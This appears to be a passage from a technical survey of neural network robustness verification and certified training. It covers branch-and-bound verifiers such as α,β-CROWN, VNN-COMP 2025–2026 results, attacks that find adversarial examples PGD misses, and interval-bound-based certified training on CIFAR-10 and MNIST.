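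### Split constraints

A search that combines fast bounds with splitting can end without an answer. Suppose a verifier works on $m' = 0.5+h_1+h_2-x_1$ at $\epsilon = 1$, leaves the slopes at zero, and splits both ReLUs instead. With both off, the margin is exactly $0.5-x_1$, and its lowest value over the whole square is −0.5, at $x_1=1$. But both ReLUs are off only where $x_1$ is zero or negative, so that point does not belong to the case. Simple bound propagation does not exclude that point, and no ReLU remains to split, so the verifier cannot settle the case.

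Xu and colleagues showed that a search of this kind is not complete, even if it goes through every case. They fixed the problem by calling a linear-programming solver where the fast bounds could not settle the matter. β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, brings the split constraints into the fast calculation. Each split ReLU gets a multiplier $\beta_j \ge 0$, and the bound becomes

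$$\max_{\alpha,\;\beta\ge0}\;\min_{x'}\;\Big[L(x',\alpha)\;-\sum_{j\,\text{on}}\beta_j z_j\;+\sum_{j\,\text{off}}\beta_j z_j\Big].$$

For every input that belongs to the case, $z_j$ is at least zero if the ReLU is on and at most zero if it is off. The extra terms can then only lower the expression, so the bound remains valid. Outside the case they can raise it, which removes misleading low points. With both multipliers at one half, the example becomes

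$$0.5 - x_1 + \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2) = 0.5,$$

and the verifier can discard the case. In a deep network, $z_j$ is not a linear function of the pixels, so the backward pass adds its term on reaching that layer.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines these methods, gained a further shortcut called Clip-and-Verify in 2025. It removes parts of a case that a bound has already shown to be safe, then tightens the intermediate bounds for the rest. On the original margin at $\epsilon=1$, the linear bound is $0.5-x_1$, so every input with $x_1<0.5$ is safe. For the remaining strip, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper lines become $0.8(z+0.5)$. The new bound on the margin is 0.1, which proves robustness without any splits. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers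 used it to shrink the problem size and the total running time by over 50% when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

### Why unstable ReLUs matter more than size

All the error in a linear relaxation comes from unstable ReLUs, and only they need splitting. A network with a million stable ReLUs and ten unstable ones has at most 2^10 cases, or about a thousand. A larger perturbation budget widens the range of every ReLU's input, which makes more of them unstable and loosens the relaxation of those already unstable.

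Moving the small network's starting point shows how much this matters. Around (1, 0) with $\epsilon=0.2$, both sums lie between 0.6 and 1.4, so both ReLUs are always on. The margin is exactly $2.5-2x_1$, and one backward pass gives its true minimum of 0.1. (Interval bounds still fail here, with −0.3.)

Now replace $h_1$, which equals $z_1$ in this region, with

$$1 + \max(0,\,z_1-1) - \max(0,\,1-z_1).$$

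The network computes the same function, but it now has two unstable ReLUs instead of one stable one. The best linear bound without splits falls from 0.1 to −0.1, so the verifier has to split. A tool called Relusplitter makes test problems harder in this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool takes a network and a property and destabilises stable ReLUs without changing what the network computes.

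Larger networks are still harder to verify, although parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a verifier will finish. Each backward pass takes longer, GPU memory limits how many cases can be held at once, and a wider layer usually has more unstable ReLUs.

### The barrier for single-neuron relaxations

Neither optimising slopes nor solving a linear program can raise the root bound in the small network above −0.5, because the upper line is already the tightest possible limit on each ReLU on its own. The relaxation allows both ReLUs to lie on their upper lines at the same input, although no real input puts both there.

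Hadi Salman and colleagues (2019) studied this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN, solves or approximates the same relaxed problem, in which each ReLU is relaxed separately, so no method in the family can beat that problem's exact solution. Computing the exact solution for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 took more than 22 years of processor time, and it did not close much of the gap between what PGD could flip and what existing verifiers could prove. Faster or more careful optimisation within the family was therefore unlikely to help much. The same limit applies to α-CROWN, even with its adjustable intermediate bounds, because solving a full linear program for every ReLU would give bounds at least as tight.

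Branch and bound gets past the barrier because each split removes one relaxation altogether. Another way is to add inequalities that link several ReLUs, called cutting planes. In the small network, $h_1+h_2$ is a bowl-shaped function of the inputs, so it cannot rise above a flat surface that meets it at the four corners of the square. That surface gives

$$h_1+h_2 \;\le\; x_1+\epsilon,$$

compared with $x_1+2\epsilon$ from the separate lines. With this one inequality, the lower bound on the margin becomes $2.5-2\epsilon$, which is exact, and the search needs no splits at any budget.

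Finding useful cuts is harder in a network with thousands of ReLUs. GCP-CROWN, an extension of α,β-CROWN, takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and gives each one a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. A later method, BICCOS, derives cuts from the search itself. Once the verifier has proved that a combination of ReLU states is safe, a cut can exclude that combination from the rest of the search. BICCOS also tries to drop any states the proof did not need, so that the cut excludes more of the search.

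Semidefinite relaxations instead link ReLUs through a matrix. They describe a ReLU with the conditions $h\ge0$, $h\ge z$ and $h(h-z)=0$, and replace the products with entries of a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. The matrix also includes products of different ReLUs' values, so it can capture relations that are lost when lines bound each ReLU separately. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the matrix.

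A stricter version also requires the matrix entries to be non-negative. Standard solvers cannot handle this version at practical sizes, but in *(DNN)^2*, Rosen (2026) factors the large matrix into smaller pieces and then searches for a certificate that the solution is the best possible. The bounds were consistently tighter than the standard semidefinite method's and often matched the exact answer. However, verifiers for CIFAR-10 still rely on linear bounds and branching, which are looser per step but fast enough to repeat many thousands of times.

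### The verification competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between more processor cores and a GPU. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for a set of queries normally total at most six hours.

In the 2025 competition, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an undecided query earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The tool with the most points on a benchmark received a score of 100, and the others received scores in proportion to their points. Tools got no bonus for finishing before the time limit. If two tools gave conflicting results, the one reporting a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof was therefore penalized only if a tool found a counterexample,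 so the competition can miss bugs in verifiers.

α,β-CROWN won the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT, which treats ReLU states as true-or-false variables and learns from combinations that fail. The third-placed PyRAT and fourth-placed CORA use zonotopes, shapes that generalise boxes by allowing slanted sides. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which add linear constraints to such shapes. The organisers also scored the 2025 results with a tolerance of one millionth for rounding differences between machines. Under that rule α,β-CROWN took the full 100 points on all 16 main-track benchmarks, and nnenum overtook NNV.

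In 2026 the main track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and 13 tools took part. The table leaves out four new tools. Its 2025 scores are the ones calculated without the tolerance.

| Tool | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Counterexamples, 2026 | Proofs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
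| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 695 | 683 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 355 | 204 |

α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of the queries. The surprise was Vibecheck, which came within 3% of its score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines most of the methods in this field, including optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based branch and bound. Building a leading verifier evidently no longer takes years of programming by a large team, at least when the methods are already published.

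SuperSimple gives an idea of what branching contributes, because it runs PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN in turn and stops without splitting anything. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and entered only 17 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN entered 24. Still, the pattern fits the small network, where a few attacks quickly find a counterexample but α-CROWN alone cannot prove robustness.

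### From competition scores to CIFAR-10 accuracy

The image benchmarks in 2025 ranged from tiny transformers to a full-sized ImageNet network.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (same size as CIFAR-10, 100 classes) | Convolutional, 17 or 19 convolutional layers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Convolutional, 17 convolutional layers | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
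| MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 | Fully connected, seven layers of 250 ReLUs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 at 1/255 | Vision transformer, two or three layers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 |

Some of the ImageNet queries allow only a single pixel to change, so the 138 million parameters do not show that verifiers can handle ordinary budgets on such a network. The CIFAR-10 transformers have only about a fiftieth as many parameters as the CIFAR-100 networks, because a transformer contains more kinds of nonlinear operation than a ReLU network, and each kind needs its own relaxation. Their clean accuracy is only about 60%, compared with more than 95% for the best adversarially trained transformer.

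The share of queries a tool solves in a competition is a poor guide to certified accuracy on an ordinary test set, because some benchmarks filter their images. For the transformer benchmark, the designers removed images that PGD could flip with 1,000 restarts, as well as images that a CROWN-like method could easily certify. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also omits images that plain CROWN can certify. This filtering makes the benchmarks better at separating strong tools.

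In a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained CIFAR-10 networks for provable robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
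|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may be the more robust of the two because the verifier left 1,433 of its images undecided. Those images alone took almost 17 days of computing time. At 8/255, the verifier decided nearly every image, even for the wide network, probably because training for the larger budget leaves fewer unstable ReLUs. That training also greatly reduces clean accuracy.

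Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major computational bottleneck for provably robust networks. The benchmark contains ten queries from each of these four networks and from each of two TinyImageNet networks. Three of each network's ten are queries that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 1,000 seconds, and the competition allows an average of six minutes per query.

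## Does formal search find label flips that attacks miss?

Formal search has found label flips for hundreds of CIFAR-10 images that an attack failed to flip. It finds fewer additional flips when stronger attacks are run first, and very few after the strongest attacks.

### The mixed-integer search on CIFAR-10

Tjeng and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks that Wong and colleagues had trained for provable robustness. The smaller one has 6,244 ReLUs and was trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and the larger one has 107,496 and was trained for 8/255. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their mixed-integer solver on the 10,000 test images, with a limit of 20 minutes per image for the solver.

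They report the error under attack, which is the share of images that the network mislabels either before or after an allowed change. On the smaller network, PGD showed an error of at least 48.23%. The solver raised that to 49.84%, and its certificates proved that the error was at most 50.20%. The figures for the larger network were 76.52%, 77.29% and 77.60%. In images, the results look like this:

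| Outcome | Smaller network, 2/255 | Larger network, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled before any change | 3,914 | 7,293 |
| PGD flips the label | 909 | 359 |
| Only the solver flips the label | 161 | 77 |
| Undecided | 36 | 31 |
| Certified | 4,980 | 2,240 |

The solver found a label flip for every image where PGD found one. PGD missed 15% of the images known to be flippable on the smaller network and 18% on the larger network.

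PGD and the best earlier proof method, which was also used to train these networks, left 536 images undecided on the smaller network. The solver flipped 161 of them and certified 339, leaving 36 undecided. On the larger network, it flipped 77 of the 200 undecided images and certified 92.

Most images were easy for the solver because few ReLUs were unstable, on average 371 in the smaller network and 1,906 in the larger one. Bounds alone also ruled out about seven of the nine wrong classes. At least half of the images needed no branching, and 95% needed at most three cases, though the hardest needed 51,010. On a machine with eight processor cores, the solver averaged 22 seconds per image for the smaller network and 15 seconds for the larger one, so a full test set took about two or three days.

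### Where PGD misses

PGD finds an adversarial example only if the gradient steps from its starting point lead to one. If the nearest adversarial example lies just inside the budget, adversarial examples probably fill only a small part of the allowed set, and few starting points lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues checked this on four MNIST networks with the same architecture, trained for budgets from 0.1 to 0.4. They computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for each vulnerable image, then ran PGD from a single random start.

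PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the budget. At the same distance, it also failed more often on networks trained for larger budgets. In the main test of these four networks, PGD missed 11% of the flippable images at a budget of 0.1 and 43% at 0.4. The two CIFAR-10 networks differ too much in architecture to confirm the trend.

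Tjeng and colleagues point out that a designer could exploit this weakness by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget. The network would then look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable.

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, found a similar pattern for attacks that look for the smallest change that flips the label. They compared several attacks with the exact minimum on 50 MNIST images, using networks with 50 and 65 ReLUs. The changes found by the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack were on average 3% and 7% larger than the minimum, but the worst were about 45% larger.

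Their own attack searches regions where the ReLU states stay the same, because a computer can find the nearest adversarial example within such a region exactly. It samples up to 1,531 points, mostly near the best adversarial examples found so far, and searches the region around each one. It found the true optimum for all 50 images on both networks, although these networks are tiny compared with a CIFAR-10 classifier.

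### Branch and bound as an attack

Zhang and colleagues designed BaB-Attack to search these regions in larger networks. A verifier usually splits the case with the lowest bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree of cases. This suits a proof, which must cover every case, but an adversarial example lies at the bottom of the tree, where every ReLU has a fixed state. BaB-Attack tries to reach the bottom quickly in three ways.

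The first is beam search, which splits eight ReLUs at once, turning one case into 256. A GPU computes a lower bound on the margin for each case, and the attack discards those with positive bounds. It draws a limited number of the others at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and splits each in the same way. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising cases.

The attack also collects near misses, which are perturbed images with small positive margins. Gradient attacks, which take little compute, find the first ones. If a ReLU has the same state in all the near misses, an adversarial example will probably share that state, so the attack fixes it without trying the alternative. This shortcut, called diving, leaves the solver a much smaller problem.

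Neighbourhood search starts from one near miss. It keeps the ReLU states on which the near misses agree, frees those on which they differ, and uses the solver to find the lowest margin. This can work where gradients give no direction. In the small network from the previous section, PGD gets stuck at (−0.5, 0). A solver that keeps $h_2$ off but lets $h_1$ switch on can move directly from there to the adversarial example at (1.5, 1.5).

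These shortcuts skip cases that may contain an adversarial example, so BaB-Attack's failure to find one does not prove robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that the beam search could become complete by returning to the skipped cases, but that this would often take too long to be feasible.

### Images that strong attacks could not flip

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues first ran strong attacks on every correctly labelled test image. They used two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, and AutoAttack. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify the images that survived. Finally, they gave BaB-Attack and an ordinary mixed-integer solver up to an hour each for every image still undecided.

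The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, with the letters used in the paper.

| Network | Certified | Flipped by the first attacks | Still undecided | Flipped by the mixed-integer solver | Flipped by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| F | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

C, D and E had adversarial training, mixed with certified training in one case. The paper's main text says F also had adversarial training, but its appendix says F had ordinary training. The appendix fits the results better, since only 900 of the 6,314 images that F labels correctly were certified.

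BaB-Attack flipped 36 of the 2,537 undecided images, or 1.4%. Six other attacks, including more powerful settings of AutoAttack, found one flip in total. The mixed-integer solver found 16 flips and averaged 14 to 31 minutes per flip. BaB-Attack took one to two minutes, though it had a GPU in addition to the eight processor cores both methods used.

The extra flips barely change the accuracy figures. On network E, attack accuracy falls from 53.49% to 53.43%. Certified accuracy is 44.35%, so nearly all of the gap of nine percentage points remains.

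BaB-Attack flipped 20 of 47 undecided images on a small MNIST network but only 32 of 616 on a larger one. Beam search alone found 6 flips on the larger network. Adding diving raised that to 10, and adding neighbourhood search instead raised it to 31, so most of the gain came from neighbourhood search, which starts at near misses.

### The two earlier networks, revisited

Zhang and colleagues also ran the first attacks and α,β-CROWN on the two networks that Tjeng and colleagues had tested. Of the 6,086 images that the smaller network labels correctly, they certified 5,015 and flipped the other 1,071, so its true error at 2/255 is 49.85%. The mixed-integer solver had left 36 images undecided, of which 35 are robust and one can be flipped.

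The larger network gave nearly the opposite result. Attacks flipped 463 images, α,β-CROWN certified 2,243, and one stayed undecided. That is 27 more flips and three more certificates than before, so most of the 31 images the solver had left undecided were vulnerable.

On both networks the standard attacks found every known flip, so BaB-Attack was not needed. Attacks that search the image directly could therefore find the 161 flips that PGD had missed on the smaller network, given enough steps, restarts and variety. Formal search had found almost all of these flips years earlier, and it was also needed to show that none remained.

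### Looking for counterexamples first

A verifier can search for counterexamples while trying to find a proof. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN starts with a PGD attack, then tries bounds without splitting the problem into cases. If neither settles the query, it begins branch and bound and looks for counterexamples again inside each case, where they may be easier to find.

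The order in which a verifier takes up the cases matters most when a counterexample exists. A proof has to discard every case whatever the order, whereas a single flip ends the search. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, present a method called ABONN that scores each unsettled case by how likely it seems to contain a counterexample:

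$$\lambda\,\frac{d}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{b}{b_{\min}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of splits so far, $K$ the number of ReLUs in the network, $b$ the negative lower bound on the margin, and $b_{\min}$ the lowest such bound. A very negative bound suggests a real violation. So does a bound that stays negative after many splits, because each split removes some of the relaxation error. ABONN sets λ to one half, so in a network with 6,244 ReLUs, 50 splits add only 0.004 to the score, and the score usually depends mostly on the bound.

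ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, which follows the branches with the highest scores but gives a bonus to those it has rarely visited. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score in a tool called Oliva. One version of Oliva always follows the branch with the highest score. The other, based on simulated annealing, often chooses branches at random early on and does so less as the search continues.

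The two tools were tested on different sets of CIFAR-10 queries, with 1,000 seconds per query. Plain branch and bound takes the cases in the order they arise.

| New method | Queries | Solved by plain branch and bound | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |
| Oliva, highest score first | 512 | 115 | 176 | 377 |
| Oliva, simulated annealing | 512 | 115 | 176 | 358 |

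Most of Oliva's advantage came from queries with a counterexample. On two of its three CIFAR-10 networks, the version that follows the highest score was typically 2.5 to 3 times as fast as plain branch and bound on such queries, and about equally fast on queries that ended in a proof.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative, because both experiments ran on an eight-core processor and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from GPUs. The results are also limited evidence about missed flips. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues adjusted the budget for each image until plain branch and bound needed at least one split, but they did not first remove the images that a strong attack could flip. Their results show that searching in a good order reaches counterexamples sooner, but PGD may have been able to find some of those counterexamples easily.

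A failed counterexample can also guide the search. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) run the real network on the image where the linear bound is lowest. If the label flips, the search ends. Otherwise, the relaxation is too loose at that image, and the method splits the ReLU whose upper line contributes most to the error there.

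The ReLU whose split removes the most error need not be the one with the widest input range. Suppose one ReLU's input lies between −2 and 18 and another's between −4 and 4. If the chosen image gives them inputs of 8 and 0, their upper lines are too high by 1 and 2. If both ReLUs have the same weight in the bound, splitting the narrower one removes more of the error.

Li and colleagues added this rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, an older splitting rule. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average number of branches fell from 1,699 to 8, but the average time fell only from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds. On another, branches fell from 63,474 to 48,757, and on a third they rose from 33,533 to 52,884 because a few difficult queries needed much larger searches.

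When no counterexample exists, a verifier can save time by bounding fewer cases. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the bound nearly always rising as splits accumulate. Its tool splits several ReLUs at once, then works out how many splits were needed to make the bound positive, without bounding every intermediate case. This cut average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries.

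### Robust but unproved, or is the search too weak?

After BaB-Attack, 2,501 images on networks C to F were still undecided. Either most of them are robust and the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it, or many have adversarial examples that no search has found.

On the larger of Tjeng and colleagues' networks, 27 of the 31 undecided images turned out to be vulnerable, which seems to support the second explanation. A similar share of hidden flips is unlikely on networks C to F, because the images there had already survived the much stronger attacks that found those 27 flips. The 31 images had survived only a weaker PGD attack and a solver that ran out of time.

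An experiment with an MNIST network supports the first explanation more directly. Tjeng and colleagues' solver could not decide 1,645 of the test images within the time limit. They then set most of the network's smallest weights to zero and rescaled the rest, which raised its ordinary test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The number of undecided images fell to 323. The solver certified 1,255 more images and found label flips for only 63 more. The altered network may be somewhat more robust than the original, but most of the undecided images were probably already robust in the original network.

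*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) likewise reports that complete verifiers often prove that networks trained with PGD are robust, including on some images that common incomplete verifiers fail to certify.

A better search might still find more flips, since BaB-Attack found 26 on network F where the mixed-integer solver had found nine. On the images it could not flip, BaB-Attack also reached lower margins than the earlier attacks had, though a low positive margin does not show that a negative one exists nearby.

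For the adversarially trained networks C, D and E, most undecided images are most likely robust, since BaB-Attack flipped only 10 of the 1,330. This is less certain for network F, because ordinary training leaves more adversarial examples to find and makes the bounds looser. Even for F, a hundred more flips would lower attack accuracy by only one percentage point, while the gap between attack and certified accuracy is almost twelve points.

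How a network is trained strongly affects how many images stay undecided. Tjeng and colleagues ran their solver on two MNIST networks with the same architecture and a budget of 0.1. On the adversarially trained network, an average of 546 ReLUs were unstable and 300 images stayed undecided. On the network trained for provable robustness, an average of only 121 were unstable, and the solver settled every image.

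## Can a network be trained so that its robustness is provable?

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image an attack finds. Certified training instead lowers a bound that the loss cannot exceed on any allowed image, or an estimate built from such a bound. A verifier can then prove much more about the trained network. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network adversarially for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. It had 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier with ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. A second network with the same architecture but certified training had 70.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same images.

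### A convex bound as the training loss

The scores a network can produce on the allowed images form a complicated, non-convex set. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclose this set in a larger convex one. They replace each unstable ReLU with the triangle between its graph and the upper line that CROWN also uses. A linear program can then find the smallest difference between the correct class's score and a rival class's score over the larger set.

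Solving such a program for every training image and every wrong class would take far too long. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual, a companion problem in which any admissible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They show that the dual has the form of a network that runs backwards, much like the pass that computes gradients. Each unstable ReLU has one free number, equivalent to the slope of its lower line. They fix this slope at $u/(u-l)$, the slope of the upper line, so a single backward pass gives the bound once $l$ and $u$ are known for every ReLU.

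Because the bound is an explicit function of the weights, gradient descent can improve it. Let $\underline{m}_j(x)$ be the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the score of class $j$. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{bound}}(x,y) = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_j(x)}\Big).$$

$L_{\text{bound}}$ is cross-entropy with each score difference replaced by its lower bound. Cross-entropy rises when any difference falls, so no allowed image can have a higher loss than $L_{\text{bound}}$.

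The network with two inputs and two ReLUs from the section on verifiers shows how much a bound can overstate the loss. At $\epsilon=1$ its smallest margin is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. The linear bound of −0.5 gives 0.97, and the interval bound of −1.5 gives 1.70.

Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional MNIST network with a provable error of at most 5.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues' concurrent semidefinite method gave a bound of 35% and applied only to two-layer networks. The CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified came from a follow-up to Wong and Kolter's work. Training these networks to be certifiable lowered their accuracy, and the smaller one labels only 60.86% of unaltered test images correctly.

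### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues put interval bounds, the fastest to compute but the loosest, into the same loss. Training with them takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, far less than adversarial training with PGD.

In an untrained network, the intervals can grow enormously from layer to layer. Training therefore starts with a budget of zero and raises it gradually to the target. Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of passes through the data for this phase, during which they also shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the bound. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues later shortened this phase by choosing starting weights that limit the growth of the intervals.

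In published results, training with tighter bounds often produced worse networks, even though tighter bounds overstate the loss less. CROWN-IBP, for example, computes the final bound with CROWN and the earlier ones with intervals. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites a benchmark in which CROWN-IBP reached 32.59% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while intervals alone reached 35.28%.

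One proposed reason is that tighter bounds give a loss that is harder to minimise. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous. For example, CROWN's usual rule gives the lower line of an unstable ReLU a slope of 1 if $u$ is larger than $-l$, and 0 otherwise. If the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 0.99, the slope is 0 and the lower line stays at 0. If a small weight update moves the upper limit to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the line drops to −1 at its left end. The bound jumps although the network has barely changed, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect it. With interval bounds, the lower limit is 0 in both cases.

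Wong and Kolter's slope does not jump in this way, but it depends on $l$ and $u$, and therefore on all the weights in earlier layers. The backward pass through a deep network multiplies many such slopes, which can make the loss so sensitive to small updates that the gradient is unreliable for choosing the next step.

Another reason is that training changes how loose the intervals are. Mao and colleagues found that interval training produces networks on which interval bounds lose less precision from layer to layer, and that training with other relaxations does not. Bounds that are useless on an ordinary network can therefore be quite good on one trained to keep them small.

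Poor tuning explains part of the paradox that looser bounds can train better networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos used an automated search to choose the training settings for each method. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, CROWN-IBP then reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for intervals alone, so looser bounds are evidently not better at every budget. One setting controls how much of CROWN's bound remains in the loss at the end of training. The best configurations kept nearly all of it at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255, where the two methods' highest certified accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

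### Mixing an attack with a bound

Pure interval training penalises a network for score differences that no real image can produce, and the network loses accuracy in reducing them. Adversarial training has the opposite fault, because the attack may miss the worst image. The leading methods for ReLU networks combine the two. The simplest of them, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average:

$$L_\alpha(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}(x,y), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

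Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the image the attack finds, and $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the loss computed from interval bounds. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives adversarial training, and $\alpha=1$ gives interval training. Raising $\alpha$ makes the network easier to verify but lowers its clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy is highest at an intermediate value of $\alpha$. On TinyImageNet, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reduced $\alpha$ in a similar loss from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose throughout. Certified accuracy rose at first, because the network labelled more images correctly, then collapsed as the network became too hard to verify.

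The best weight for the interval loss depends strongly on the perturbation budget. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.004 can affect training because interval losses can be very large.

CC-IBP mixes the score differences instead of the losses. For each wrong class, it adds $1-\alpha$ times the difference on the attacked image to $\alpha$ times the interval bound, then computes the cross-entropy from the results. SABR computes intervals over a smaller box of radius $\tau\epsilon$, placed inside the allowed set so that it contains the attacked image. In the two-ReLU network at $\epsilon=1$, if the attack finds the worst point, (1, 1), CC-IBP uses a margin of $0.5-2\alpha$ and SABR uses $0.5-2\tau$. As $\alpha$ or $\tau$ rises from 0 to 1, the margin moves smoothly from the true minimum of 0.5 to the interval bound of −1.5. De Palma and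 colleagues, who introduced MTL-IBP and CC-IBP in 2024, call losses with this property expressive and consider the property crucial to good results.

A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so unlike Wong and Kolter's loss, it cannot prove robustness by itself. The certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

### Learning from a robust teacher

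Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiably trained ones, both on clean images and under attack. In 2026, two methods used an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a student with the same architecture.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the student's features towards the teacher's. The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, $h$ for the student and $h^t$ for the teacher. Ideally the term would be

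$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|h(x')-h^t(x)\|_2^2,$$

so that the student's features stay close to the teacher's on every allowed image. Computing this maximum exactly is impractical, so CC-Dist mixes the student's features on the attacked image with interval bounds on them, using the same $\alpha$ as in the rest of the loss.

De Palma trained CIFAR-10 networks six times with and without the teacher. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the teacher raised mean clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%, accuracy under attack from 69.03% to 70.62%, and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, it added about one percentage point of clean accuracy but had no clear effect on certified accuracy. The teacher has to be robust, since teachers with ordinary training gave worse results.

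AD-CERT, the method that *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces, leaves the interval loss as it is and replaces the attack loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}(x,y).$$

The student has to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. This sets a finite target for the margin between scores, whereas an ordinary attack loss reaches zero only if the margin grows without limit. If the teacher gives "automobile" a probability of 0.8 and "truck" 0.1, the student's scores for the two classes should differ by log 8, or about 2.1. The finite target may make the loss smoother and reduce how much training inflates the network's scores.

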